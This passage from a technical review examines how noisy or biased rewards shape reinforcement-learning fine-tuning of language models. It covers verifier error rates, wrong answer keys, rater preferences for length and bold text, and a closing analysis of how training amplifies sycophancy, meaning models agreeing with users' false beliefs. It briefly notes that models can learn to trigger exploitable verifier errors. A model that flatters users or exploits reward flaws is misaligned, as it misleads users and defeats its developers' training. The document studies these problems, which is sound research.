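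The division can also distort what a model learns when the rewards are accurate but the outcome is uncertain. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast events such as policy decisions by stating a probability for each possible outcome. They used scoring rules under which a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability it actually believes. One is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event gives a penalty of 2(1 − p)² if the event happens and 2p² if it doesn't, where p is the stated probability that it happens.

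Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's sampled forecasts are all close to that. If the event happens, small differences between forecasts change their scores in proportion to 1 − p, or 0.3, where p is the forecast. If it doesn't happen, the same differences change the scores in proportion to p, or 0.7. The scores are therefore closer together when the likelier outcome occurs, so dividing by their standard deviation gives that outcome extra weight. The weights become 0.7/0.3 for the event happening and 0.3/0.7 for it not happening, a ratio of 84 to 16, so the algorithm pushes the forecasts towards 84%. Once they get there, the same calculation gives 93%, and the push continues towards certainty.

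Ye and colleagues prove a version for any number of outcomes, extending earlier work by Bereket and Leskovec on yes-or-no events. In the limit of large groups, the training target for each outcome is its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the scores when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that the targets add up to one. Subtracting the mean does not shift the targets. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or move probability between outcomes.

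To test this, they trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the division, and compared its forecasts of 230 real events. The division made the probabilities steadily worse during training, whether the reward was the Brier score or a logarithmic score. The model remained about as good at picking the most likely outcome but became too sure of it, so a developer who checked only whether the top prediction was right would have missed the problem.

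### One request, several human answers

Chance also partly determines whose judgment supplies the reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters using Reddit threads, where the individual human answers are available. In these threads, people ask for films similar to ones they have enjoyed, and others reply with suggestions. The researchers used 72,233 such requests to train models to write a list of 20 titles. The requests had an average of 5.3 responders, although 41% had only one. Where several people replied, 88% of the titles were each suggested by only one person.

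The leading method until then, Rank-GRPO, turns each responder's reply into a separate training example. It samples eight lists for the request and rewards each position that holds a title this responder suggested. The same reply scores all eight lists, so one person's taste determines which lists score highest. A list full of good suggestions from the other four responders may receive no reward.

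Li, Jiang and colleagues sampled eight lists for each of 500 film requests with at least two responders, using a 2-billion-parameter model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Which responder the algorithm drew explained 85% of the variance in the lists' advantages (95% confidence interval 84% to 87%), compared with 66% in a similar dataset for books and 79% in one for music. In 55% of the film comparisons, all eight lists missed everything the drawn responder had suggested, so the model learned nothing from them.

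Their alternative, ReMaRk, rewards a title if any of the responders suggested it, and samples every request equally often instead of once per responder. They compared it with Rank-GRPO in ten combinations of model and dataset, using models of 2 to 35 billion parameters, and measured recall, the share of a responder's titles that appear in the model's list. In all ten, ReMaRk needed only 25% to 53% as many steps to match the recall that Rank-GRPO reached after 2,000. After 2,000 steps, ReMaRk's recall was 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points higher. For the 2-billion-parameter model, recall on film requests was 15.4% before reinforcement learning, 21.0% with Rank-GRPO and 22.5% with ReMaRk.

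Much of the harm from the noise was slower training. In seven comparisons, the researchers continued training until neither method improved, and ReMaRk never scored significantly lower than Rank-GRPO on the test set. In four of the seven, ReMaRk reached Rank-GRPO's best validation score in 18% to 63% of the computing time. In the other three, Rank-GRPO's best validation score was slightly but not significantly higher.

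Sampling 16 lists per request instead of 8, with half as many requests per step, slightly lowered Rank-GRPO's recall. More lists give a better comparison between them, but one person's taste still decides which list wins. Discarding groups whose lists all scored the same helped little and tripled the time per step.

Recall may overstate ReMaRk's performance, since the researchers score the method against the same kind of human suggestions that supply its reward. They also asked two AI judges, which did not see the responders' suggestions, to compare the two methods' lists. The judges preferred ReMaRk's lists in 56% and 58% of cases for a 9-billion-parameter model after 2,000 steps. They had no clear preference for a 4-billion-parameter model trained until neither method improved further.

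### Averaging the responders, and when the division helps

ReMaRk changes the training objective, because a title that one person suggested now counts as much as one that everybody suggested. Averaging the reward over the responders is a purer test of the noise explanation. If two out of five people suggested a film, drawing one responder gives a reward of 1 40% of the time and 0 otherwise, while averaging gives 0.4 every time. Li, Jiang and colleagues prove that, if the algorithm divides by a fixed number, averaging leaves the expected update unchanged and can only reduce its variance.

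They then averaged over one, two, four or all of the responders and measured recall on validation data for the 2-billion-parameter model:

| Responders averaged | One fixed scale for all groups | Each group divided by its own standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 24.3% |
| 4 | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| All | 24.9% | 23.7% |

With a fixed scale, recall rises as averaging over more responders removes more of the noise. With GRPO's usual division, recall rises up to four responders and then falls. The researchers suggest that averaging creates small fractional rewards, which the division inflates. If one of 40 people suggested a film, its reward is 0.025. If only one of the eight lists contains that film and the others get no reward at that position, the division gives that list an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if all 40 people had suggested it.

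This problem can be avoided. The runs in the table sampled requests in proportion to their number of responders, which favours the requests with the smallest fractions. When the researchers sampled every request equally, averaging with the usual division did as well as ReMaRk. Averaging Rank-GRPO's finished advantages over the responders, instead of the rewards, also avoids the problem, and raised recall by 0.93 points over three runs with different random seeds.

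The same study found evidence for dividing by each group's standard deviation. On the 2-billion-parameter model, ReMaRk's recall was 0.69 points higher when each group had its own scale than when the whole batch shared one. Even Rank-GRPO, whose reward is much noisier, did 0.53 points better with group scales. For ReMaRk, the advantage disappeared at 4 and 9 billion parameters. These rewards are all hits or misses, so a group's standard deviation can't be tiny unless it is zero. The division may help here by giving more weight to groups in which only one list contained a suitable title.

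This fits Li, Zhang and colleagues' finding that the division hurts under a reward model, whose scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Settings that work with pass-or-fail marks may therefore not work with finely graded scores.

Li, Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on ProtoQA, a dataset in which about 100 people answered each of several thousand everyday questions. The model lists ten answers, and recall is the share of respondents whose answer appears among them. After 250 steps, recall was about 42% when training rewarded one respondent's answer at a time and about 46% when it rewarded any answer that a respondent gave, a gain of 3.7 points. Averaging the advantages over respondents gave about half that gain. In a single longer run of 500 steps, the gap on the test set narrowed to about one point and was no longer significant, although rewarding any respondent's answer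 needed only 42% of the steps to match the best validation score of the one-respondent method.

Both tasks suit this approach unusually well because a list can include several people's answers. The model can name one responder's favourite film and still name another's. But when half the raters want the model to refuse a request and half want it to comply, no answer satisfies both groups. Rewarding any answer that at least one rater accepts would give refusal and compliance the same score and leave the conflict unresolved.

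### Why shrinking the differences is no cure

Training can slow down if a developer tries to offset the magnification of small differences by making all differences in reward smaller. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound grows as the reward variance falls, in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Shrinking every difference to a tenth of its size cuts the variance by a factor of 100 and raises the bound by a factor of about 4.6.

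Researchers demonstrated the effect with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing reward model to stand in for true human preferences. They squeezed that model's scores together without changing the order of any two answers, which produced a perfectly accurate reward with low variance. They compared it with five ordinary reward models that ranked pairs of the policy's answers correctly only 59% to 66% of the time but gave them more widely spread scores. The training algorithm subtracted a mean but didn't divide by the standard deviation. The true reward rose more slowly under the perfectly accurate model than under less accurate ones.

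For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training directly on the unsqueezed true reward. This advantage did not last, because with longer training on an imperfect reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall. A combination of variance and accuracy predicted early progress best, and its correlation with the increase in true reward after one pass was 0.94. Best-of-N selection doesn't need high variance, because it uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

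The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that separates one model's answers well may give nearly equal scores to another's. The same could happen within a single training run, because as a model's answers become more alike, the differences in quality between them shrink, but the noise in their scores may not. A reward model that was useful at the start could then rank later answers mostly by noise, and GRPO's division by the scores' standard deviation would keep the resulting advantages as large as before.

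Rescaling the rewards can't prevent this, because it shrinks the noise and the real differences by the same factor. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the model learns more slowly from both. If it also divides by the group's standard deviation, the rescaling cancels out of the advantages. A developer has to reduce the noise relative to the real differences in quality, as Li, Jiang and colleagues did by scoring each list against every responder.

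## When does noise only slow learning, and when does it change the result?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how much noise training can tolerate. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards on 40% of a model's mathematics questions and found that it still improved almost as much as with correct rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that reversing up to 30% of rewards on programming problems reduced performance only slightly. But *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports that wrong answer keys lowered a model's score by 8 to 10 percentage points.

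All three results can be true, because the studies introduced different kinds of error. Random errors tend to cancel out over many updates, but errors that recur whenever the model gets the same question do not. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

### How much signal survives random errors

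A verifier can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the rates of these two errors into a single number:

$$J \;=\; 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that rewards right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones.

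Suppose a verifier rewards 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A right answer then earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap between them, J, is 0.7, and with a perfect verifier it would be 1. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, so only this gap can push the model towards right answers, and the expected learning signal is proportional to J.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. In a large group, the average advantage of right answers therefore exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. If half of the answers are right and the verifier mismarks 30% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J falls from 1 to 0.4 while σ stays at 0.5, so the gap falls from 2 to 0.8.

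Rad and colleagues use this result to follow the share of wrong answers, p, through training. They treat each prompt as a choice between a few recurring ways of answering it, and average over the accidents of sampling. In the simplest case, with one right way and one wrong way, p changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \;=\; -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, training has no direction and the model only drifts. Below zero, wrong answers take over. Noise that leaves J above zero changes the speed but not the destination, and Rad and colleagues estimate that at J = 0.5 the same progress takes roughly twice as many steps.

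That estimate is too optimistic for the end of training. With a perfect verifier, σ becomes small once nearly every answer is right, so GRPO's division by σ magnifies the effect of the few remaining wrong answers, and their share falls in proportion to 1/t². A verifier that sometimes rejects right answers keeps σ from shrinking, and the share of wrong answers then falls only in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the share to a hundredth takes 10 times as many steps in the first case and 100 times as many in the second. With a fixed training budget, this delay lowers final accuracy.

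A KL penalty makes the loss permanent. Random errors shrink the reward gaps, which has the same effect as dividing β by J. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and β is 0.1. The best policy is right 99.98% of the time with a perfect verifier, 93% of the time at J = 0.4, and 65% of the time at J = 0.2. Further training would not help, because the policy has reached the point where the penalty balances the reward.

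### Crossing zero in practice

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions on Python programming. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 problems, using GRPO with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. Unit tests marked each program, and the researchers flipped some at random before the marks reached the training algorithm. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

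| J | Wrong programs rewarded | Right programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

At every level of noise, the model changed in the direction the theory predicts. At J = 0.7, it improved 73% as much as it did with correct marks. The runs were too short to show whether those with noisy marks would eventually catch up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

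At J = −0.1, the verifier rewarded wrong programs only slightly more often than right ones, yet the model lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems. Part of this loss may come from the training software, which gives zero reward to answers that exceed the length limit, even if they were on the right track. A failing model may write more of these answers, which would push J down further.

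In the two settings with J = 0.3, rewarding wrong programs did more damage than rejecting right ones, so J alone doesn't determine how much harm noise does. Division by σ is a likely reason. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, a verifier whose only errors are false negatives gives almost every program a zero, so σ is small and the advantage gap is more than twice as large as with false positives. The theory predicts the reverse late in training, because errors disappear fastest when the verifier never rejects a right answer, but these models were far from that stage.

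### What rater agreement implies about J

The same scale works for human raters if every comparison has one right answer. Suppose two raters each pick the wrong answer with probability e, independently of each other, so that each has J = 1 − 2e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which makes their agreement rate a = (1−e)² + e². Multiplying this out gives 2a − 1 = (1−2e)², and therefore

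$$J \;=\; \sqrt{2a-1}$$

InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives J ≈ 0.67, close to the programming verifier's 0.7. Even the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers gives about 0.51. On this reading, ordinary disagreement between raters would make RLHF slower and more expensive, but would rarely train the model toward worse answers.

The assumption fails on contested questions, because they have no single right answer for raters to miss. In the earlier example of two camps, 54.5% of all labels favour answer A, so a random label has J = +0.09 by the larger camp's standard and J = −0.09 by the smaller camp's. Training on these labels is slow learning by the first standard and learning the wrong answer by the second, and further training cannot settle which standard is correct.

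The formula can also overstate J when there is a right answer. The earlier raters, who saw a clear winner on half of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, agreed 75% of the time, which gives J ≈ 0.71. But J is 1 on the clear pairs and 0 on the others, so its true average is 0.5. The square root gives the true average only if every pair is equally difficult, and otherwise the result is too high.

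### Learning from rewards that are 40% wrong

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems without a KL penalty. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm that estimates the baseline with a separate model instead of the group's average. For a random share of questions, they reversed the rewards of all four sampled answers, so that right answers received 0 and wrong ones 1. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. Training failed at 50%, where J is zero.

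These results agree with the theory about where learning stops, but the theory doesn't explain why the final score at J = 0.2 is so close to the clean one. Lv and colleagues explain much of this with a separate run, in which they rewarded the model for using phrases common in careful reasoning and never checked its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, before the reasoning grew so long that the model ran out of space to answer. Most of the improvement from 5% therefore required no information about which answers were right. They conclude that training mainly brings out reasoning that the model acquired in pretraining.

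The model may also have seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contaminated training data explains many surprising results with Qwen models. In its main measurement, as Gupta and Joshi report it, the closely related Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each problem, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. Their review also covers work by Shao and colleagues, in which entirely random rewards raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. These gains largely vanished on a newer test, and Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The cause is still disputed, but MATH-500 is a poor test of how much a Qwen model learns from its rewards.

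Other models tolerate less noise. Lv and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-8B performed poorly with flipped rewards and did worse than Qwen even without them. According to Gupta and Joshi's account of those experiments, Llama collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped. J is 0.4 in that case, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. The theory averages over random variation in sampling, which may matter more for a model that rarely finds a right answer, but neither paper tests this explanation.

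### Flipping one answer or the whole group

Plesner and colleagues ran a less familiar test of noise on newer models. They kept the error rate fixed and changed which rewards were wrong together. They trained the models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and evaluated them on 90 others. A program's reward was the share of tests it passed, with a deduction for answers that contained no code block.

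The first experiment reversed every test result for a whole group of answers at once, with a new random draw each time a problem came up in training. For Qwen3 8B, the average score late in training was 0.890 with correct rewards. It stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, and was about two points lower at 30%. From 40%, it fell substantially. These estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

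Then they compared four kinds of flip at the same rate of 10%. The table gives each model's best validation score.

| What a flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every test, for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every test, for a single answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for a single answer | 0.854 | 0.875 |

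Flips that affected the whole group lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while flips of single answers lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6 points. The difference appears in both models, but its size is uncertain because most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs.

Reversing all the rewards in a group flips the sign of each answer's advantage but doesn't change its size. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and after a reversal they are −1, −1, +1 and +1. If 10% of groups are reversed, they cancel the effect of another 10% on average, which leaves 80% of the correct update. In general, if a share p of groups is reversed, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the correct one, and this factor equals J.

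Flipping each answer's reward independently scrambles the order within the group instead. If each reward has a 10% chance of being flipped, all eight rewards in a group of eight are correct only 43% of the time. The damage is greatest on hard problems. If one answer in eight is right, the flips reward about 10% of the many wrong answers, which raises σ from 0.33 to 0.40, so the advantage gap falls to about 66% of its clean value. Reversing 10% of whole groups would leave the gap at 80%.

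Lv and colleagues, by contrast, thought that individual flips would only slow training, with little effect on the final result, so they reversed rewards by question. Each view could be right for its own algorithm, since PPO does not divide by the standard deviation of a small group.

The results on single answers are more relevant to human judgment, because a tired rater may misjudge one answer out of eight but is unlikely to rank all eight in exactly the reverse order. The figures that best support "good enough" therefore come from an error that raters seldom make. Some of the improvement in these experiments also came from learning to produce a code block in time, because the researchers kept the deduction for a missing one no matter how many test results they flipped.

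### Why training tolerates errors that selection does not

Random errors do much less harm when training can average over them. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) compared the effect of the same faulty verifier on training and on best-of-N selection, using a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on school mathematics. The verifier flipped 10% of its marks on individual answers. Two GRPO runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that training with correct marks produced, while choosing the best of 32 answers kept only 57% of the possible improvement.

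To see why, suppose only one of 32 answers is right. About three wrong answers will pass by mistake, and the right one will fail 10% of the time. Picking at random among the answers that pass finds the right one only about 27% of the time. In training, mistakes like these reward different wrong answers from one prompt to the next, so they don't consistently reinforce any single wrong answer.

Hou goes further and argues that GRPO's normalisation exactly removes the first-order effect of random flips, because multiplying every reward by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. This seems mistaken. Flips shrink the average reward gap, but each actual reward is still 0 or 1, so σ does not shrink along with the gap and, by the formula J/σ, some of the signal is lost. Hou's two runs at a 30% flip rate had kept 61% and 83% of the improvement at the last point where all runs could be compared,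 which also suggests a loss.

Averaging does not help if the reward measures the wrong thing. When Hou rewarded answers only for using the required format, 97% of answers used it, but the model kept just 30% and 16% of the improvement in accuracy.

### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang studied an error that recurs every time. They began with an existing dataset that labeled each mathematics problem with a supposedly wrong answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Earlier work had treated all of these labels as wrong and found that training on them did little harm. Zhu and Kang used a stronger model and manual checks to look for labels that were valid alternative answers or differed from the correct answer only in notation. They removed 16.4% of the data, mostly labels that turned out to be right, which left 12,769 problems.

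The model trained on this cleaned set of errors scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and 8.5 and 10.0 points lower on two groups of competition problems. As the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 100%, the average gap grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points. Training on wrong labels alone still improved the model's first attempts slightly, about as much as rewarding correct formatting did. But when the model had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training.

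Calculating J separately for each question shows how a wrong answer key differs from random flips. With a wrong key, the verifier rejects every right answer, so the false-negative rate is 100%. If 30% of the model's wrong answers match the key, the false-positive rate is 30% and J is −0.3. A random flip may not recur the next time the question comes up, but a wrong key rewards the same mistake on every pass, and the model already tends to make that mistake. Zhu and Kang found that the average reward during training was 149% higher on wrong labels than on correct ones, and that the model explored fewer alternatives.

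Keys made of random whole numbers did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. J is slightly below zero for these keys, rather than exactly zero as one might expect for a meaningless key, because a random number is almost never the right answer, so the few answers the verifier rewards are nearly always wrong.

Zhu and Kang also examined human errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with SQL database queries. They found errors in 372 (62%) of 600 randomly sampled training examples and corrected them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. Some of BIRD's errors come from ambiguous questions. If the corrections and the test set resolve these ambiguities in the same way, the models may have improved partly by learning a particular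 reading of the questions, rather than by learning to write better queries.

"Destructive" fits the heavily mislabelled data that Zhu and Kang found in practice, but it is a strong word for a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise. An algorithm designed to correct for noisy rewards did not reliably recover the loss on either task, even when it was given the true error rates for the mathematics problems. It assumes that errors are equally likely on every question, which is not true here.

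### What the 58 studies have in common

Gupta and Joshi find the same division in their review of the wider literature. Random errors mostly delay learning. Repeated errors that a model can't exploit gradually lower its accuracy or have a limited effect. The most dangerous errors are ones a model can learn to trigger, because they can stall training or make it collapse even when they are rare at first.

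Random errors can still greatly reduce accuracy. The review describes experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty, either of which can turn slower learning into a lower final score. They also left out the usual cap on the size of each update, and restoring it in a short test raised the result under noise by about 6 points.

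The evidence for these conclusions is narrower than the number of studies suggests. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several important results rest on a single run. Gupta and Joshi therefore compare the direction of effects across studies, but not their size.

### From answer keys to human preferences

Nearly all of these findings come from tasks with answers that a program can check. An older paper, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), tested noisy preferences more directly. It used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on pairs of Reddit summaries and pairs of chatbot replies. The experiment treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. Those scores determined which answer in each pair was better and, after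 training, how often the new model's answers beat those of the starting model.

The researchers then introduced errors into the preferences. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where J is only 0.1, but made the model worse at 50%. The point where training starts to do harm is therefore close to the one Rad and colleagues later found with programming tests.

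Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise: uniform flips, flips that were more common on near-ties, and random errors in the score of each answer. At the same overall rate, all three did similar harm, so they concluded that the rate mattered more than the type. This is compatible with Gupta and Joshi's seemingly opposite conclusion, because all three kinds were random and none favoured a feature that the model could learn to produce, such as length.

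Lv and colleagues also tested rewards learned from human judgments. They trained three reward models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of helpfulness judgments, and stopped them at 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy on held-out labels. They then used each reward model to train a copy of Qwen-2.5-7B, and GPT-4o compared the copies' answers to 200 prompts. The copy trained with the 85% model beat the 75% model's copy by a net 4% of comparisons and the 65% model's copy by a net 25%. Accuracy may not fully explain these differences, because the less accurate reward models also gave less varied scores, which can slow training on their own.

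These experiments suggest that the rule about J also holds for preferences when raters share a standard and make independent mistakes. Developers usually collect each label once and reuse it, but this matters less than one might expect. Random mistakes on thousands of different pairs have no common pattern, so a reward model that has to fit all of them largely averages them out. Zhu and Kang's labels were harmful because their errors matched the model's existing tendencies.

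The human equivalent is a mistake that both the raters and the model tend to favor, such as the non-working web links that Anthropic's crowd workers often preferred. Agreement rates can't reveal such a mistake, because J = √(2a−1) gives only the size of J, not its sign. Two raters who each pick the worse answer 70% of the time agree on 58% of pairs, the same rate as two who each pick the better answer 70% of the time. A dataset can therefore have an overall J well above zero and still make the model worse on every pair of this kind.

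## How does a slight lean among raters become a strong habit in the model?

Accidental clicks on the wrong answer largely cancel out because they go in both directions. But when raters slightly favour longer, more confident or more agreeable answers, the resulting errors go in the same direction, and a model can learn to produce whatever the raters favour.

### When quality is close, style decides

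A small bias among raters has most of its effect on near-ties. Suppose raters judge mainly by quality but unconsciously give the longer answer a bonus of 0.2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the shorter answer is three points better, the bonus lowers the chance that raters choose it from 95% to 94%. If the two answers are equally good, the bonus raises the chance that they choose the longer one from 50% to 55%.

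Collecting more labels does not remove the bonus for longer answers. Over 10,000 near-ties, chance typically shifts the longer answer's share of votes by about half a percentage point, while the bonus shifts it by five points, so the reward model can learn the bonus quite precisely. With the exponential reweighting described earlier, a policy that starts out giving long and short answers equally often will give the long one 88% of the time at β = 0.1.

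Leans of this size appear in real votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. It estimated the effect of each feature of an answer, controlling for the other features and for which model wrote it. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which turns an even chance into 52.6%. The figure was 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary.

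The association with bold text was weaker in conversations with several turns (3%) than in those with one (16%), while the association with vocabulary changed little. Perhaps people rely on what they can see at a glance until they have read more. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

A larger raw preference for long answers can be misleading. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, but the lowest-rated models often gave very short answers, so voters may have been choosing complete answers over incomplete ones.

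*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated features such as a list format or technical jargon by having a language model add one feature to an answer while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, the study compared reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose jargon far more often than people did, and contradicted the human majority more than half the time.

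A slight lean can become a strong habit partly because a reward model that gives each answer a single score rewards the feature raters lean toward on every pair, as with length earlier.

### When training amplifies a behaviour

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-studied example. Shapira and colleagues define it narrowly as agreeing with a false belief the user has stated or implied. In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure."

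Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each of the reference model's answers by e^(r/β). The rate of agreement under that policy is therefore the reference model's average of g·e^(r/β), divided by Z, its average of e^(r/β). Subtracting the original rate gives their main theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\;=\;\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

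A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore increases any measurable behaviour, such as length or refusal, exactly when the reference model's answers that show more of it tend to have a higher exponential weight.

When optimisation is weak (β is large), the exponential is nearly a straight line and the reward itself can take its place. If the reference model agrees with probability p, the change is then approximately

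$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\times\,(\text{average reward for agreeing}-\text{average reward for correcting})$$

The factor p(1−p) measures how much the reference model's answers vary between agreeing and correcting. If the model always corrects the false belief, even a very biased reward has no agreeing answers to make more likely. The table gives the exact results when every agreeing answer scores 0.1 points more than every correction.

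| Reference model agrees | Policy agrees at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 96% |
| 20% | 22% | 40% | 99.98% |
| 50% | 52% | 73% | 99.995% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that a reference model confident in its knowledge is effectively safe from this amplification. That holds for moderate optimisation, but at β = 0.01 (second row) a behaviour that began in one answer in a thousand can become dominant.

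Strong optimisation can also move the policy away from the type of answer with the higher average score, because it depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are excellent, score 3. Corrections then average only 0.15. A policy that starts at 50% agreement rises to 58% at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it almost never agrees, because it has learned to give the excellent corrections.

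### How raters create the reward gap

Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, don't directly show whether raters favour agreement, so Shapira and colleagues use mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind. They average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and there are enough data, this average equals the average reward for agreeing answers minus the average reward for corrections.

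A majority preference for agreement does not guarantee a positive gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are gently supportive and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are +0.41 for the supportive answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, and their weighted average is −0.09. Very weak optimisation therefore makes agreement slightly rarer.

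This exception matters little at a typical β. At β = 0.1, a policy that began by agreeing 50% of the time would end up agreeing 98% of the time, because training discards the absurd answers and keeps the supportive ones. The model can also learn to agree when raters usually prefer the correction. If 10% of agreeing answers win 99% of the time and the rest win 40%, raters prefer the correction in 54% of mixed pairs. The average reward gap still favours agreement, and strong optimisation shifts the model towards the most appealing agreeing answers.

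The Bradley–Terry model never fits perfectly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of their result that allows for errors. If the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by two percentage points on average, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the gap is certain to be positive once the average log-odds exceed 0.22. If every mixed pair had the same odds, that threshold would be a preference of about 55.5%.

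Raters could lean towards agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that strain from the work also contributes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the lean is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is most likely to hold the belief in question.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured the lean in three public datasets. An AI judge assessed whether each user's claim was valid and scored how far each answer agreed with it, from strong challenge to explicit validation.

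| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Preferred answer agrees less | Difference, all claims | Difference, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The lean is small, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. On valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. But they also point out that if users in the data are usually right, a reward model may learn from correct labels to reward agreement in general, even with users who are wrong.

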